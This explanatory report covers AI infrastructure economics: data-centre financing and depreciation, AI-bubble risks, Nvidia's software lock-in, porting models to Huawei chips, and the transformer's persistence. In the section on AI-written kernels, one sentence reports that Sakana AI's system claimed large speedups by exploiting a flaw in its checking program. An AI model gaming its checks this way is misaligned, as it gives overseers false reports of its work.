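Hyperion's electricity supply also involves the utility Entergy, which is building gas plants for it. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in November that one of these plants was over budget and that Entergy wanted to build seven more, for a possible total of ten. Louisiana's regulators plan to vote on the seven on 16 December 2026, although local groups have asked a judge to stop the vote (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). Gas plants usually run for decades, while Meta's first leases last four years. If Meta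 left, Entergy would have to find other buyers for the power, or someone would have to pay for unneeded plants. Entergy and its regulators therefore have their own reasons to want a large data centre in Richland Parish, whoever occupies it.

### Running a campus and renewing it

The owner of the typical 200 MW campus might keep it open at a loss but decline to re-equip it, because its electricity costs far less than its computing equipment. If the campus draws its full 200 MW all year, it uses 200 × 8,760 = 1,752,000 megawatt-hours, which cost about $105 million at an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour. The $5.6 billion of computing equipment, written off over five years, costs $1.12 billion a year, more than ten times as much as the electricity.

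Suppose demand is weak and the campus earns only $500 million a year. It makes a heavy loss because its income covers less than half the cost of its equipment. But closing it would give up that $500 million to save $105 million in electricity, plus some staff and maintenance costs, so the owner will keep it running even if the price of electricity doubles.

The decision changes when the equipment wears out, because the owner has not yet spent the further $5.6 billion that a new set would cost. Five more years of revenue at $500 million a year would leave about $2 billion after paying for electricity, so the owner will not buy a new set unless it expects demand to recover.

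Over the 20 years for which Meta may lease Hyperion, a campus like this would need four sets of equipment. Together they would cost $22.4 billion at today's prices, against $2.6 billion for the building and its power infrastructure. About nine-tenths of the capital would therefore go on equipment that somebody has to decide whether to replace every five years or so. A data centre limits the choice of new chips mainly through the power it can deliver and the heat it can remove, and these limits are looser than those a railway gauge places on new rolling stock.

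A company that already owns a powered building can install a new generation of chips for $5.6 billion, about a third less than the $8.2 billion a newcomer has to spend. This saving depends on the building suiting the new chips, which it may not. Racks of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, but current AI racks can draw well over 100 and increasingly need liquid cooling, so many older data centres need extensive alterations before they can house AI racks.

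Contracts already signed also pay for part of the next round of investment. But if the owners of this layer lost confidence in it, most of its momentum would fade within one or two generations of chips. The buildings, power plants and debts would last longer, possibly longer than the demand that justified them.

### How long the chips last

That calculation depends on the equipment lasting five years. The equipment would cost $1.87 billion a year if it lasted three years and $0.93 billion a year if it lasted six.

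Estimates of the useful life of AI chips differ widely. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, puts it at one to three years, citing rapid obsolescence and wear from constant heavy use (Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*). Meta's accounts imply nearly six years for its servers and network equipment. In the first quarter of 2026, it recorded $4.38 billion of depreciation, an annual rate of $17.5 billion, on equipment that had cost an average of about $102 billion. That equipment includes more than AI chips, and the depreciation schedule is Meta's own forecast. A longer schedule increases its reported profits.

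In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI arranged to lease Nvidia chips for five years from a financing vehicle with about $12.5 billion of debt secured on the chips. According to findvalue23, the lenders would earn about 12.5%. They evidently expected the chips to generate income for about five years, but wanted a high return for the risk that the chips would not.

Part of the disagreement is about what "useful" means. A chip can be worth running even if it never repays its purchase price. Suppose the campus earns $1.225 billion in its first year, just enough to cover that year's depreciation and electricity. If the rental price of its computing then falls by 30% a year, its income stays above the electricity bill for about seven years, or three and a half if the price halves every year. The owner doesn't recover the $5.6 billion in either case.

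Data centres replace chips sooner when power is scarce, because an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to do more computing. They keep chips longer when new ones are hard to get, and would also do so in a crash, because a three-year-old accelerator doesn't become obsolete if nobody is buying better ones.

### Electricity and memory as reverse salients

Electricity now lags furthest behind the rest of the system. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the 183 GW due by 2032 would use as much electricity as about 155 million average households, more than the United States has. The country had about 50 GW of data centre capacity in March 2026 and another 36 GW under construction. A new site can wait several years for grid capacity, transmission and permits. In June 2026 federal regulators approved a reform meant to cut connection times to about 90 days, but AEI (2026) points out that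 the reform cannot speed up construction of power lines or generators.

Developers have responded by moving to places with spare power, and in Louisiana by having new gas plants built. A gas plant that opens to supply one generation of chips will probably still be running several chip generations later, so building one turns a commitment of a few years into one of decades.

Memory is a second constraint. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly enough. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Buyers have reacted to shortages of AI hardware by ordering years ahead. The nine companies in the Wall Street Journal analysis had $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments by August 2026, for memory, processors and much else, and Meta had set aside $5 billion under a single multi-year purchase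 agreement. Neither figure shows how much is for memory.

Shortages make a working data centre more valuable, because competitors cannot easily build another. But a developer who has borrowed to build one and cannot get the hardware to fill it has debts and no income. Van Nieuwerburgh lists this among the main risks to lenders.

### Whether the boom will last

Investors began to doubt the AI build-out in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. Three weeks after the November fall, the Bank of England warned that the scale of AI borrowing was making the global financial system more vulnerable. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and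 Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by investment-grade companies. The Bank put hyperscalers' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

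Critics worry less about the size of the debt than about the chance that many of the obligations will come due together. A slump in demand would lower the value of every campus at once, triggering guarantees like Meta's just as the companies' own income was falling. Suppliers also finance their customers. Nvidia, for example, put about $2 billion into the vehicle that bought its chips for xAI. Van Nieuwerburgh found that shares in data centre landlords, once fairly steady, now move about as much as the stock market as a whole. A slump would probably leave stranded assets, meaning equipment and buildings that lose their value long before they wear out. The consultancy Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off.

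The main counterargument is that demand is growing very fast. The investor Tunguz calculates that to support the expected debt, annual revenue would have to rise from roughly $150 billion to $1.35 trillion in five years, or 55% a year. Google's cloud business is growing by 82%, Microsoft's by 43% and Amazon's by 37%, and growth is speeding up. This is encouraging but inconclusive, because Microsoft and Amazon are below the required rate and all three would have to sustain it as their revenue becomes much larger.

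Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer future growth from investment in AI. They estimate that AI would add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative American growth by 2030, depending on the scenario. Investment on this scale is evidence that well-informed companies expect a great deal from AI, but it is compatible with results that differ by a factor of more than ten. Companies also invested heavily in fibre before the crash of the early 2000s.

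A fall in share prices has little direct effect on existing data centres. Their owners will keep running them as long as revenue covers electricity and staff, and new equipment will keep arriving for some time under signed orders. The fall has more effect on purchases that companies have not yet committed to, especially if they must borrow to make them. Meta, Alphabet and Oracle already have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their operations bring in, although Oracle expects to turn positive in 2028. Existing data centres are therefore fairly safe for several years, but reaching the forecast 183 GW depends on lenders remaining confident throughout.

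### What a bust would leave behind

Earlier booms ruined many investors but left useful infrastructure behind. Kshirsagar argues that the AI boom may not. Railway track laid in the 1880s was still worth using in the 1920s, and power stations from the 1920s and 1930s ran for 40 or 50 years. When telecoms companies failed after 2000, other firms bought their fibre cheaply, and much of it is still in use. On this view, a warehouse of two-year-old accelerators would be little help to a newcomer competing with companies that own the latest ones.

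Kshirsagar also argues that the owners of AI infrastructure may keep more of the gains than railways did. Railways charged by weight and distance, and could not take a share of a farmer's better harvest. They could not see which crops were most profitable, and rarely went into farming themselves. AI providers charge by use with no regulator capping their rates, can see which of their customers' products succeed, and often sell competing products. Kshirsagar thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best way to counter this.

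The point about durability is right for each dollar spent but less clear for the total. About a third of the forecast investment, some $3.3 trillion, would go into buildings and power infrastructure that could last for decades. It is harder to say whether anyone else could use them. A hall designed for liquid-cooled racks suits few tenants except those with similar racks, whereas fibre carries any kind of traffic. Generators and grid connections are more adaptable, though some will be far from other customers.

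Kshirsagar's view of the chips themselves is probably too pessimistic. Kshirsagar uses the shortest plausible lifetime and assumes that the largest companies would keep buying new hardware after a bust. If those companies cut back sharply, older chips would be cheap and stay competitive for longer.

The argument about who benefits is also open to dispute. American railways came under the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but by Kshirsagar's own account the constraints on them took nearly two more decades to become effective. The absence of such rules early in AI's development therefore does not show that they will never come. Kshirsagar also describes OpenAI as structurally dependent on Microsoft. In October 2025, however, banks were preparing $38 billion of loans for two sites that Oracle would use in its partnership with OpenAI, which suggests that the leading developers can make suppliers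 compete for their business.

In 2002, when the telecoms sector crashed, only 2.7% of American fibre-optic lines were in use, but the rest could stay in the ground for years at almost no cost until demand caught up. An idle AI accelerator, by contrast, loses value for as long as better ones are coming out, so a long slump would waste most of what the industry had spent on computing. Power plants could sit idle until demand recovered, but their owners would want somebody to pay for them in the meantime.

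## Chips and the software written for them

An owner who replaces accelerators about every five years could in principle buy from a different maker each time, but software makes this hard. Engineers have to translate code written for Nvidia's chips, or write an equivalent, before it can run on a Google TPU, and their time is much of the cost of switching. That cost is trivial for a company buying a million accelerators but can be prohibitive for one buying sixteen.

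### From PyTorch to the chip

Most researchers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, a library of ready-made mathematical operations. A line of PyTorch code might multiply two large tables of numbers without specifying a chip. To run that line, PyTorch needs a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on one kind of chip. A compiler can merge several operations into a single kernel, and a runtime sends the kernels to the chip in order. Models too big for one chip also need a communication library to pass numbers between chips. Anyone offering a model to many users adds a serving engine, such as the open-source vLLM, which groups the users' requests.

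| Step | On Nvidia chips | On Huawei's Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch | PyTorch with an add-on, torch_npu |
| Serving engine | vLLM | vLLM-Ascend, a separate plugin |
| Compiler | TorchInductor, or Nvidia's own tools | Huawei's graph compiler |
| Kernels | CUDA libraries | CANN operator library |
| Communication | NCCL | HCCL |

The model code is almost the same in both columns, but nearly everything below it differs. (CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA.) A researcher who uses only common operations may never notice the differences, because other people have already written the kernels. Problems start when a model needs an operation that the chip's library lacks. The work may then fall back to an ordinary processor. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) warn in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that this can make response times jump.

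A kernel can also be correct but slow. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a survey, reports that fetching a number from memory outside the chip takes hundreds of times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. When a language model generates text, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. A good kernel reduces the waiting by keeping data on the chip, and writing one requires detailed knowledge of that chip's memory.

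Knowledge of how to write fast software for a chip goes out of date even between chips from the same company. FlashAttention-2, a kernel for attention, the transformer's central operation, reached 50–73% of peak speed on Nvidia's A100 but only about 35% on the next generation, the H100. Its developers had to write a third version to use the H100's new features. Nvidia therefore loses some of its software lead with each generation of chips, although the tools and the engineers who know how to write the next version carry over.

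### How CUDA got ahead

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for other kinds of arithmetic. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained a neural network on two Nvidia gaming cards and won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and other laboratories copied both the method and the hardware. Nvidia released a library of neural-network kernels in 2014, and the developers of the main frameworks built on it. The contest looks like one of Arthur's small events, but luck doesn't fully explain the outcome, since Nvidia had been paying for CUDA for years before AI gave it much of a return.

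After that, the choices of researchers and buyers reinforced each other. Researchers tested new models on Nvidia chips because their laboratories owned them, so the kernels for a new design were usually available for Nvidia chips first. Buyers then chose Nvidia because new models ran on its chips without extra work, and the sales paid for more engineers and libraries. These are the learning and network effects of Arthur's model, and Nvidia profits from them. 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's competitors, puts the price of a top accelerator at about $30,000 and Nvidia's profit margin at 75%, about 20 percentage points above its closest rival's.

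Nvidia can spend those profits defending its position. In December 2025 it licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up whose chips generate text unusually fast, for a reported $20 billion, and Groq's founder and core engineers joined Nvidia. Nvidia also sells networking and cooling equipment. Its long relationship with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC secures it scarce production capacity, which a rival would need even if its software were perfect.

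### What a switch costs

Patel and Singh conclude that software is the largest practical barrier to using chips other than GPUs, and that immature compilers and kernels hold these alternatives back more than any lack of raw capability.

The hardware figures support the second half of that claim. To generate one word fragment for a single user, a chip must read the whole model from memory, so its maximum speed is roughly its memory bandwidth divided by the model's size. For a 140-gigabyte model, that is 8,000 / 140 = 57 fragments a second on Nvidia's B200 and 7,370 / 140 = 53 on Google's Ironwood TPU. Storing the model's numbers less precisely would reduce memory traffic, but it would help both chips equally. The two chips also have almost the same peak arithmetic speed.

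The best measurement of the software gap comes from a test of a chip made by AMD, the second-largest maker of GPUs. AMD's MI300X is rated at 1,307 trillion operations a second, about a third more than the H100. When the research firm SemiAnalysis tested it independently, it reached about 620 trillion, or 47% of its rating, and was slower than the H100. Patel and Singh attribute this to AMD's immature software. But the test dates from December 2024, and AMD has had two years to improve since then. Much of Patel and Singh's other evidence is judgements about how mature each company's tools are, so their survey is better evidence of who is ahead than of how large the gap is now.

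A July 2026 field study shows in detail what switching away from GPUs involves. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes setting up two demanding models on a single machine with 16 Huawei Ascend 910 chips. One was a 300-gigabyte version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which graded twenty other language models' answers to questions about values and safety. The other was a 540-gigabyte model that combined DeepSeek's text model with a component for reading images.

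Getting both to work took twelve patches to Huawei's version of vLLM. Several of the faults had gone unnoticed because the standard set-up ran each model as a single stage. The image model was so large that Yu had to split it into two stages. One fault corrupted the model's output without producing an error message, by merging streams of data that should have stayed separate as they passed between the two stages.

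Under sustained load, the chips also sometimes tried to read from memory addresses that did not exist, which stopped the service. Yu could not trace these faults because they arose inside Huawei's compiled kernels and appeared only as numerical codes. Yu therefore ran a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed. Yu also switched off several features that make models faster, because they gave wrong results or were unstable. The grading service worked best with about four streams of requests at a time. With six, each stream slowed to roughly a fifth of its earlier speed and total output fell.

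Both models eventually ran correctly. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of questions about pictures and diagrams, and matched or beat the results from its original software. Yu's main conclusion is that engineering effort, more than the price of the hardware, dominated the total cost. Much of that effort recurs as a "portability tax", Yu's term for the work of patching, tuning and checking everything again whenever the software changes version.

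The study has limits, most of which Yu acknowledges. It covers one machine and one version of the software, and the two models were deliberately hard cases, so a simpler model would probably have caused less trouble. Yu counted patches rather than hours worked and did not run a matched speed test on Nvidia chips. The study is strong evidence about the kinds of problem a newcomer meets, but it cannot show how much more it costs to deploy on Ascend.

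Checking makes up much of the cost of switching chips, because a different chip can change a model's answers. Computers round off as they add, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals, and the differences build up through a network's layers. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which accuracy varied by up to 9%, partly because of the hardware. A hospital or bank that has validated a model on one chip may have to repeat the validation on another.

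Whether porting software to new chips saves money depends mostly on scale. Suppose a port needs a permanent team of ten engineers at $300,000 a year each, and the new chips do the same work for 30% less. The team costs $3 million a year, so switching saves money only for a buyer who would otherwise spend more than $10 million a year on hardware ($3 million / 0.3). The 200-megawatt campus described earlier uses up $1.12 billion of computing equipment a year, so it would save $336 million, over a hundred times the cost of the team. A firm with 16 accelerators at $30,000 each, replaced every five years, would save about $29,000 a year, less than a tenth of one engineer's pay.

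### China's forced switch

Chinese developers have had to make this switch whether or not it was worthwhile. The United States began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese authorities also reportedly urged DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI developers, to train on Huawei's hardware.

In Arthur's terms, an export control removes the leading technology from the choices of a large group of buyers, which no affordable subsidy could do. Those buyers must then adopt an alternative, however far behind it is. As they use it, they improve it for the next buyer, because each team that fixes a fault in Huawei's software can share the fix. Yu expects later releases to fix many of the twelve faults. The first users do most of the work of making the platform usable, though much of the benefit goes to later users.

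By late 2026 the switch from Nvidia to Chinese chips had gone further in running models than in training them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model entirely on Nvidia chips. According to reports collected by Ríos and colleagues, it trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, though it has not disclosed the training hardware in V4's documentation. It reportedly serves V4 on Huawei's Ascend 950, at prices well below those of comparable American models. Ríos and colleagues could not tell whether the low prices came from cheaper chips, tighter integration or subsidies. Among the notable laboratories in their audit, only Zhipu AI had documented training on Ascend. Alibaba reportedly combines Nvidia chips with its own.

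DeepSeek could serve V4 at scale on Huawei's chips in the same year that Yu needed twelve patches to run models from the same family. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek had newer chips and Yu had added an image component that the standard software was not written to handle. But DeepSeek also adapted V4 to Huawei's hardware during development, which someone who downloads a finished model cannot do.

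Switching to Chinese chips still means accepting lower performance and limited supply. American chips have higher peak performance, and Ríos and colleagues found that it is rising faster than that of Chinese chips. Chinese companies also reportedly obtain restricted chips illegally, which suggests that many of them would still choose Nvidia if they could. At the end of 2025, Huawei accounted for about 3% of the computing power that the five main suppliers shipped worldwide. Even so, analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90% of China's market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Ascend shows little sign of spreading beyond China. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI hardware, assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it has seen no evidence of significant sales elsewhere.

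### Where the hold is loosening

Estimates of Nvidia's market share range from about 60% to 90%, depending on what they count. The most useful measure for comparing technologies is computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses it in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of H100. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses the same unit for the last quarter of 2025:

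| Supplier | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

These estimates use chips' rated performance, and a chip with poor software may deliver far less. *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. 虎嗅网 gives Nvidia about 90% of the accelerator market but doesn't explain what it measured. A figure that high would make sense if it counted revenue from chips sold to other companies, because Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips for their own data centres and Nvidia's high prices raise its share of revenue.

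Of the alternatives with recent figures, Google's chips are growing fastest in absolute terms. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power was twice that of the previous quarter's shipments and about twice Google's total for the last quarter of 2025.

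Two leading model families depend heavily on chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains Gemini on TPUs. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that Anthropic runs its Claude models on over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million TPUs. Patel and Singh report that one Amazon cluster of roughly 500,000 Trainium chips both trains and serves Claude. Anthropic also uses Nvidia chips and does not disclose how it divides the work. These cases show that a laboratory can build frontier models without CUDA, though both companies had exceptional advantages, since Google designs its own chips and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

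OpenAI has moved less far. It still uses mostly Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, but it has agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, as has Meta, and is designing its own chip with Broadcom. AMD's data-centre revenue, which includes ordinary server processors, more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion a quarter, or about $27 billion a year at that rate. Martin (2026) reports in *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* that Nvidia expects sales of up to $428 billion in 2026 and growth of 75% the year after. AMD could therefore grow very fast for several years and still be a small competitor.

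Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading further into inference, the running of finished models. This is evidence against the idea that its hold is weakening. Many analysts had expected that hold to be weaker in inference than in training because inference work is more predictable.

Portable programming languages could make it easier for everyone to switch chips. Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets a programmer describe an operation on blocks of data, and a compiler then produces the code for a particular chip. AMD offers a more direct converter, hipify, which translates CUDA code into AMD's similar language. Both are gateway technologies, like the rotary converter in the history of electricity, and both are imperfect. Somebody must write and maintain a Triton compiler for each kind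 of chip, and the fastest kernels still rely on features that only one chip has. PyTorch's TorchInductor, which generates Triton code on Nvidia and AMD chips, did not work at all in Yu's set-up. Triton also helps Nvidia as well as its rivals, because it makes Nvidia's chips easier to program.

AI systems that write kernels also reduce this cost, because they replace some of the scarce engineers. KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark, tests how well models turn PyTorch programs into fast GPU kernels. In early 2025, the best models wrote correct code that matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than a fifth of its tasks. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is now a poor guide to their ability. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve agent had sped up a kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini is trained on TPUs, so the result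 shows that AI can improve code for a chip that has far fewer human experts than Nvidia's chips do.

Neither result measures a complete move from one vendor to another. Yu's experience suggests what an agent could take over. Most of the twelve patches corrected readable source code, some of it after crashes that pointed to the fault, and coding agents are good at this kind of work. An agent would struggle more with errors inside Huawei's compiled kernels, for the same reason Yu did. It would also need a reliable way to check its results. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the originals, then found that its system had exploited a flaw in the checking program. Engineers can check a port by comparing its output step by step with that of the old version, which still runs on the old chips.

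AI may help Nvidia's platform most at first, since models learn from public code, and much more of that code is written for CUDA than for CANN. But CUDA's lead is largely accumulated engineering work, so anything that makes such work easier makes the lead less valuable.

### Who is locked in

Software does not lock in the largest buyers. They spend enough to pay many times over for porting their software to other chips, and several have already done so. They continue to buy from Nvidia partly because they need every chip they can get. 虎嗅网 reports that cloud companies are building data centres faster than the supply of chips is growing, and that most of their capital spending still goes to Nvidia. They probably also buy from Nvidia because a cloud company that rents out accelerators has to offer the kind its customers' software can use.

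Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most capacity therefore belongs to companies that could afford to change chips, even though most organisations that use AI could not.

A business that only sends requests to somebody else's model has no reason to care which chip the model runs on. A firm that runs a popular open model on its own machines can switch to another vendor's chips fairly easily if a serving engine already supports the model on them, because somebody else has done the port. It still has to test the results and keep up with new versions.

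Small organisations that do something unusual, such as a university group with a new kind of model or a start-up with its own kernels, depend most on CUDA. They need operations that no other vendor's library contains, and they buy too few chips to justify writing them. Such groups produce many of the open models that others download. Ríos and colleagues examined 3,876 of the most popular open models and found signs of Nvidia hardware in 1,581. More than 40% gave no indication of the hardware used, so Nvidia's share among models with any detectable hardware was at least two-thirds. The method may overstate this share somewhat, because it treats a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of training on Nvidia chips, and some developers mention CUDA only to explain how to run the model.

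These small groups also influence what the large ones can do. If researchers try new designs on Nvidia chips first, kernels for those designs still have to be written for every other chip, and a laboratory that has left CUDA must keep paying engineers to write them.

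## Why the transformer has stayed dominant

Most of the kernels those engineers write are for one neural network design, the transformer. Nobody owns it, and developers could choose another design each time they train a new model from scratch. Yet from about 2018 to 2025, nearly every leading language model used it. One explanation is that the transformer was the best design available. Another is that so much software, data and skill had been built up around it that a better design could not compete. Both are partly true. Since early 2026, developers have begun to replace part of the design.

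### How attention works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of d numbers. The number d is the model's width. Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. For each token, the model computes three more lists, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token in the text to get a score for each, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole operation is

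Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the length of each key, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with that length. Softmax replaces each score x with eˣ, then divides each result by the sum of its row.

Google Research's *Transformer*, the company's announcement of the design, uses the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". Suppose that for "bank" the word "river" scores 4 and two other words score 1 each. The weights are then 54.6 / 60 = 91% for "river" and 4.5% for each of the others, so the model's new description of "bank" consists mostly of information from "river". (Models that generate text let each token use only the tokens before it.)

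Recurrent neural networks, the standard design for text before 2017, process one token at a time and update a running summary, so the thousandth step cannot start until the previous 999 are done. During training, a transformer has the whole text available and processes all 1,000 tokens together as a few large matrix multiplications, the operation accelerators do best. It also makes better use of memory because it can fetch its weights once and apply them to all 1,000 tokens, whereas a recurrent network processing a single text fetches them again for every token.

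This advantage applies to training and to processing a prompt. When a transformer generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the transformer too has to produce them one at a time.

### When the quadratic cost matters

Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. The rest of the layer's work grows only in proportion to length. In a standard layer of width d, four d × d tables of weights produce the queries, keys, values and output, and a feed-forward block that processes each token separately has two more tables of d × 4d, for a total of 12d² weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so these tables need 24·n·d² operations for n tokens. Attention needs another 4·n²·d operations, half to compute the scores and half to sum the values. The two counts are equal when n =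 6d, or about 49,000 tokens for a model with a width of 8,192.

The last column below shows what such a model would save by replacing attention in three-quarters of its layers with something of negligible cost:

| Length of text (tokens) | Attention's share of the work | Saving from replacing three-quarters of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4% | 3% |
| 49,152 | 50% | 38% |
| 200,000 | 80% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 71% |

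OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had a width of 12,288 and could process at most 2,048 tokens at a time. Attention took under 3% of its arithmetic, so even a perfect replacement would have saved very little computation. The computation attention required became a serious problem only when developers wanted models to process whole books and code repositories, or to work for hours as agents, adding to the text with every action.

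Attention became a bottleneck at shorter context lengths as large models adopted mixture of experts. In this design, which most large models now use, a router sends each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, which reduces feed-forward computation but not attention. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, for example, has 397 billion weights but uses only 17 billion for each token, or about 34 billion operations. If all 60 of its layers used full attention, attention would require as much computation as everything else once a new token had about 17,000 tokens before it. In Hughes's terms, progress in the feed-forward blocks turned attention into a reverse salient.

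Attention also uses memory. A model stores old keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with every token. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, an essay on what might follow the transformer, puts the cache at roughly 320 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model reading a million tokens. The model's weights take up another 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. Nvidia's B200 can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, so even if one chip could hold all 460 gigabytes, having to read the cache as well as the weights for each new token would cut its top speed from 57 tokens a second to 17.

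The same essay cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the computation attention requires must grow quadratically with input length unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof doesn't show whether a model needs attention to handle language well.

### How adoption reinforced the design

The transformer had a real advantage in 2017, and each group that adopted it made it cheaper for the next group to use. Engineers wrote three generations of the FlashAttention kernel for successive Nvidia chips, and serving engines such as vLLM managed KV caches efficiently. Researchers published scaling laws, which predict how a transformer's accuracy improves with more data, parameters and computing power. A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could therefore estimate the result in advance, but making the same estimate for a new design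 required a series of experiments first. Developers could also adapt the growing number of trained transformers for a small fraction of what the models had cost to train.

Even small tools were built as if every model were a transformer. A user on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that a calculator for KV-cache memory treated all 60 of Qwen3.5's layers as full attention when only 15 are. That error alone would make the estimate four times too high. Someone can fix one such fault in an afternoon, but people working with a new design encounter many of them.

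In *Podcast episode*, Potts (2022) interviewed Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech who had just prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years. Rush had concluded that nothing important about the core structure had changed, and that code from 2017 would still look familiar. He expected developers of very large models to avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed, because training such a model means planning years ahead and assembling the computing power. He also expected chip makers to build the transformer into their hardware, which would make other designs even harder to explore.

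Some chip makers now adapt to the transformer. Extropic, a start-up, makes chips whose circuits behave randomly by design, and in the long term it aims to develop new kinds of model suited to them. But Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) presents a family of "transformer-like" models for its Z1 chip, because the demand is for running transformers.

### The hardware lottery

In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example was deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s but could do little with them until they began using GPUs about twenty years later.

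*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument about the transformer. Seol argues that GPUs built for dense matrix multiplication made the transformer the easiest architecture to use, and that the field then mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. Seol points out that the human cortex uses differently structured tissue for different tasks, whereas AI developers use nearly the same network for text, images and sound. A mixture of experts doesn't change this, because the experts all have the same structure. The comparison with the brain is weak evidence about engineering, because the brain didn't evolve under the constraints of GPU hardware. Seol's stronger point is that convolutional networks, which have the geometry of images built in, reached good results with much less data than later designs needed.

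The transformer's competitors provide more direct evidence. Chips clearly influenced Mamba, an alternative described below. Its designers changed the second version so that it would run well as matrix multiplications. According to the survey *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025), this made the model slightly less expressive but much faster to train on modern accelerators.

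Hooker's argument shows that a design's success on today's machines is poor evidence that it would succeed on all possible machines, but not that a better design exists or that the transformer would be outperformed on some other chip. A good fit with the chips on sale is also an advantage for a developer who has to use them.

### What the alternatives change

Linear attention removes the softmax. The model then no longer needs to keep each old key and value separately and can add them into a single table S, the state:

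Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

The model reads from the state by multiplying it by the current query. The state stays the same size regardless of text length, so the computation per token is constant and the total grows in proportion to length. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that one linear attention unit of width d is equivalent to a recurrent network whose memory holds d² + d numbers. Linear attention thus returns to the older recurrent approach, in a form that accelerators can train in parallel.

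Alternatives with a fixed amount of memory have imperfect recall. A table with 128 rows can give exact answers for at most 128 independent keys, after which new entries interfere with old ones. Full attention keeps every entry and can look up any of them. Fichtl and colleagues cite proofs that models with fixed memory cannot copy arbitrarily long texts or recall arbitrarily many facts from them, however much they are trained. Transformers also have theoretical limits, but the alternatives share most of them and have others of their own.

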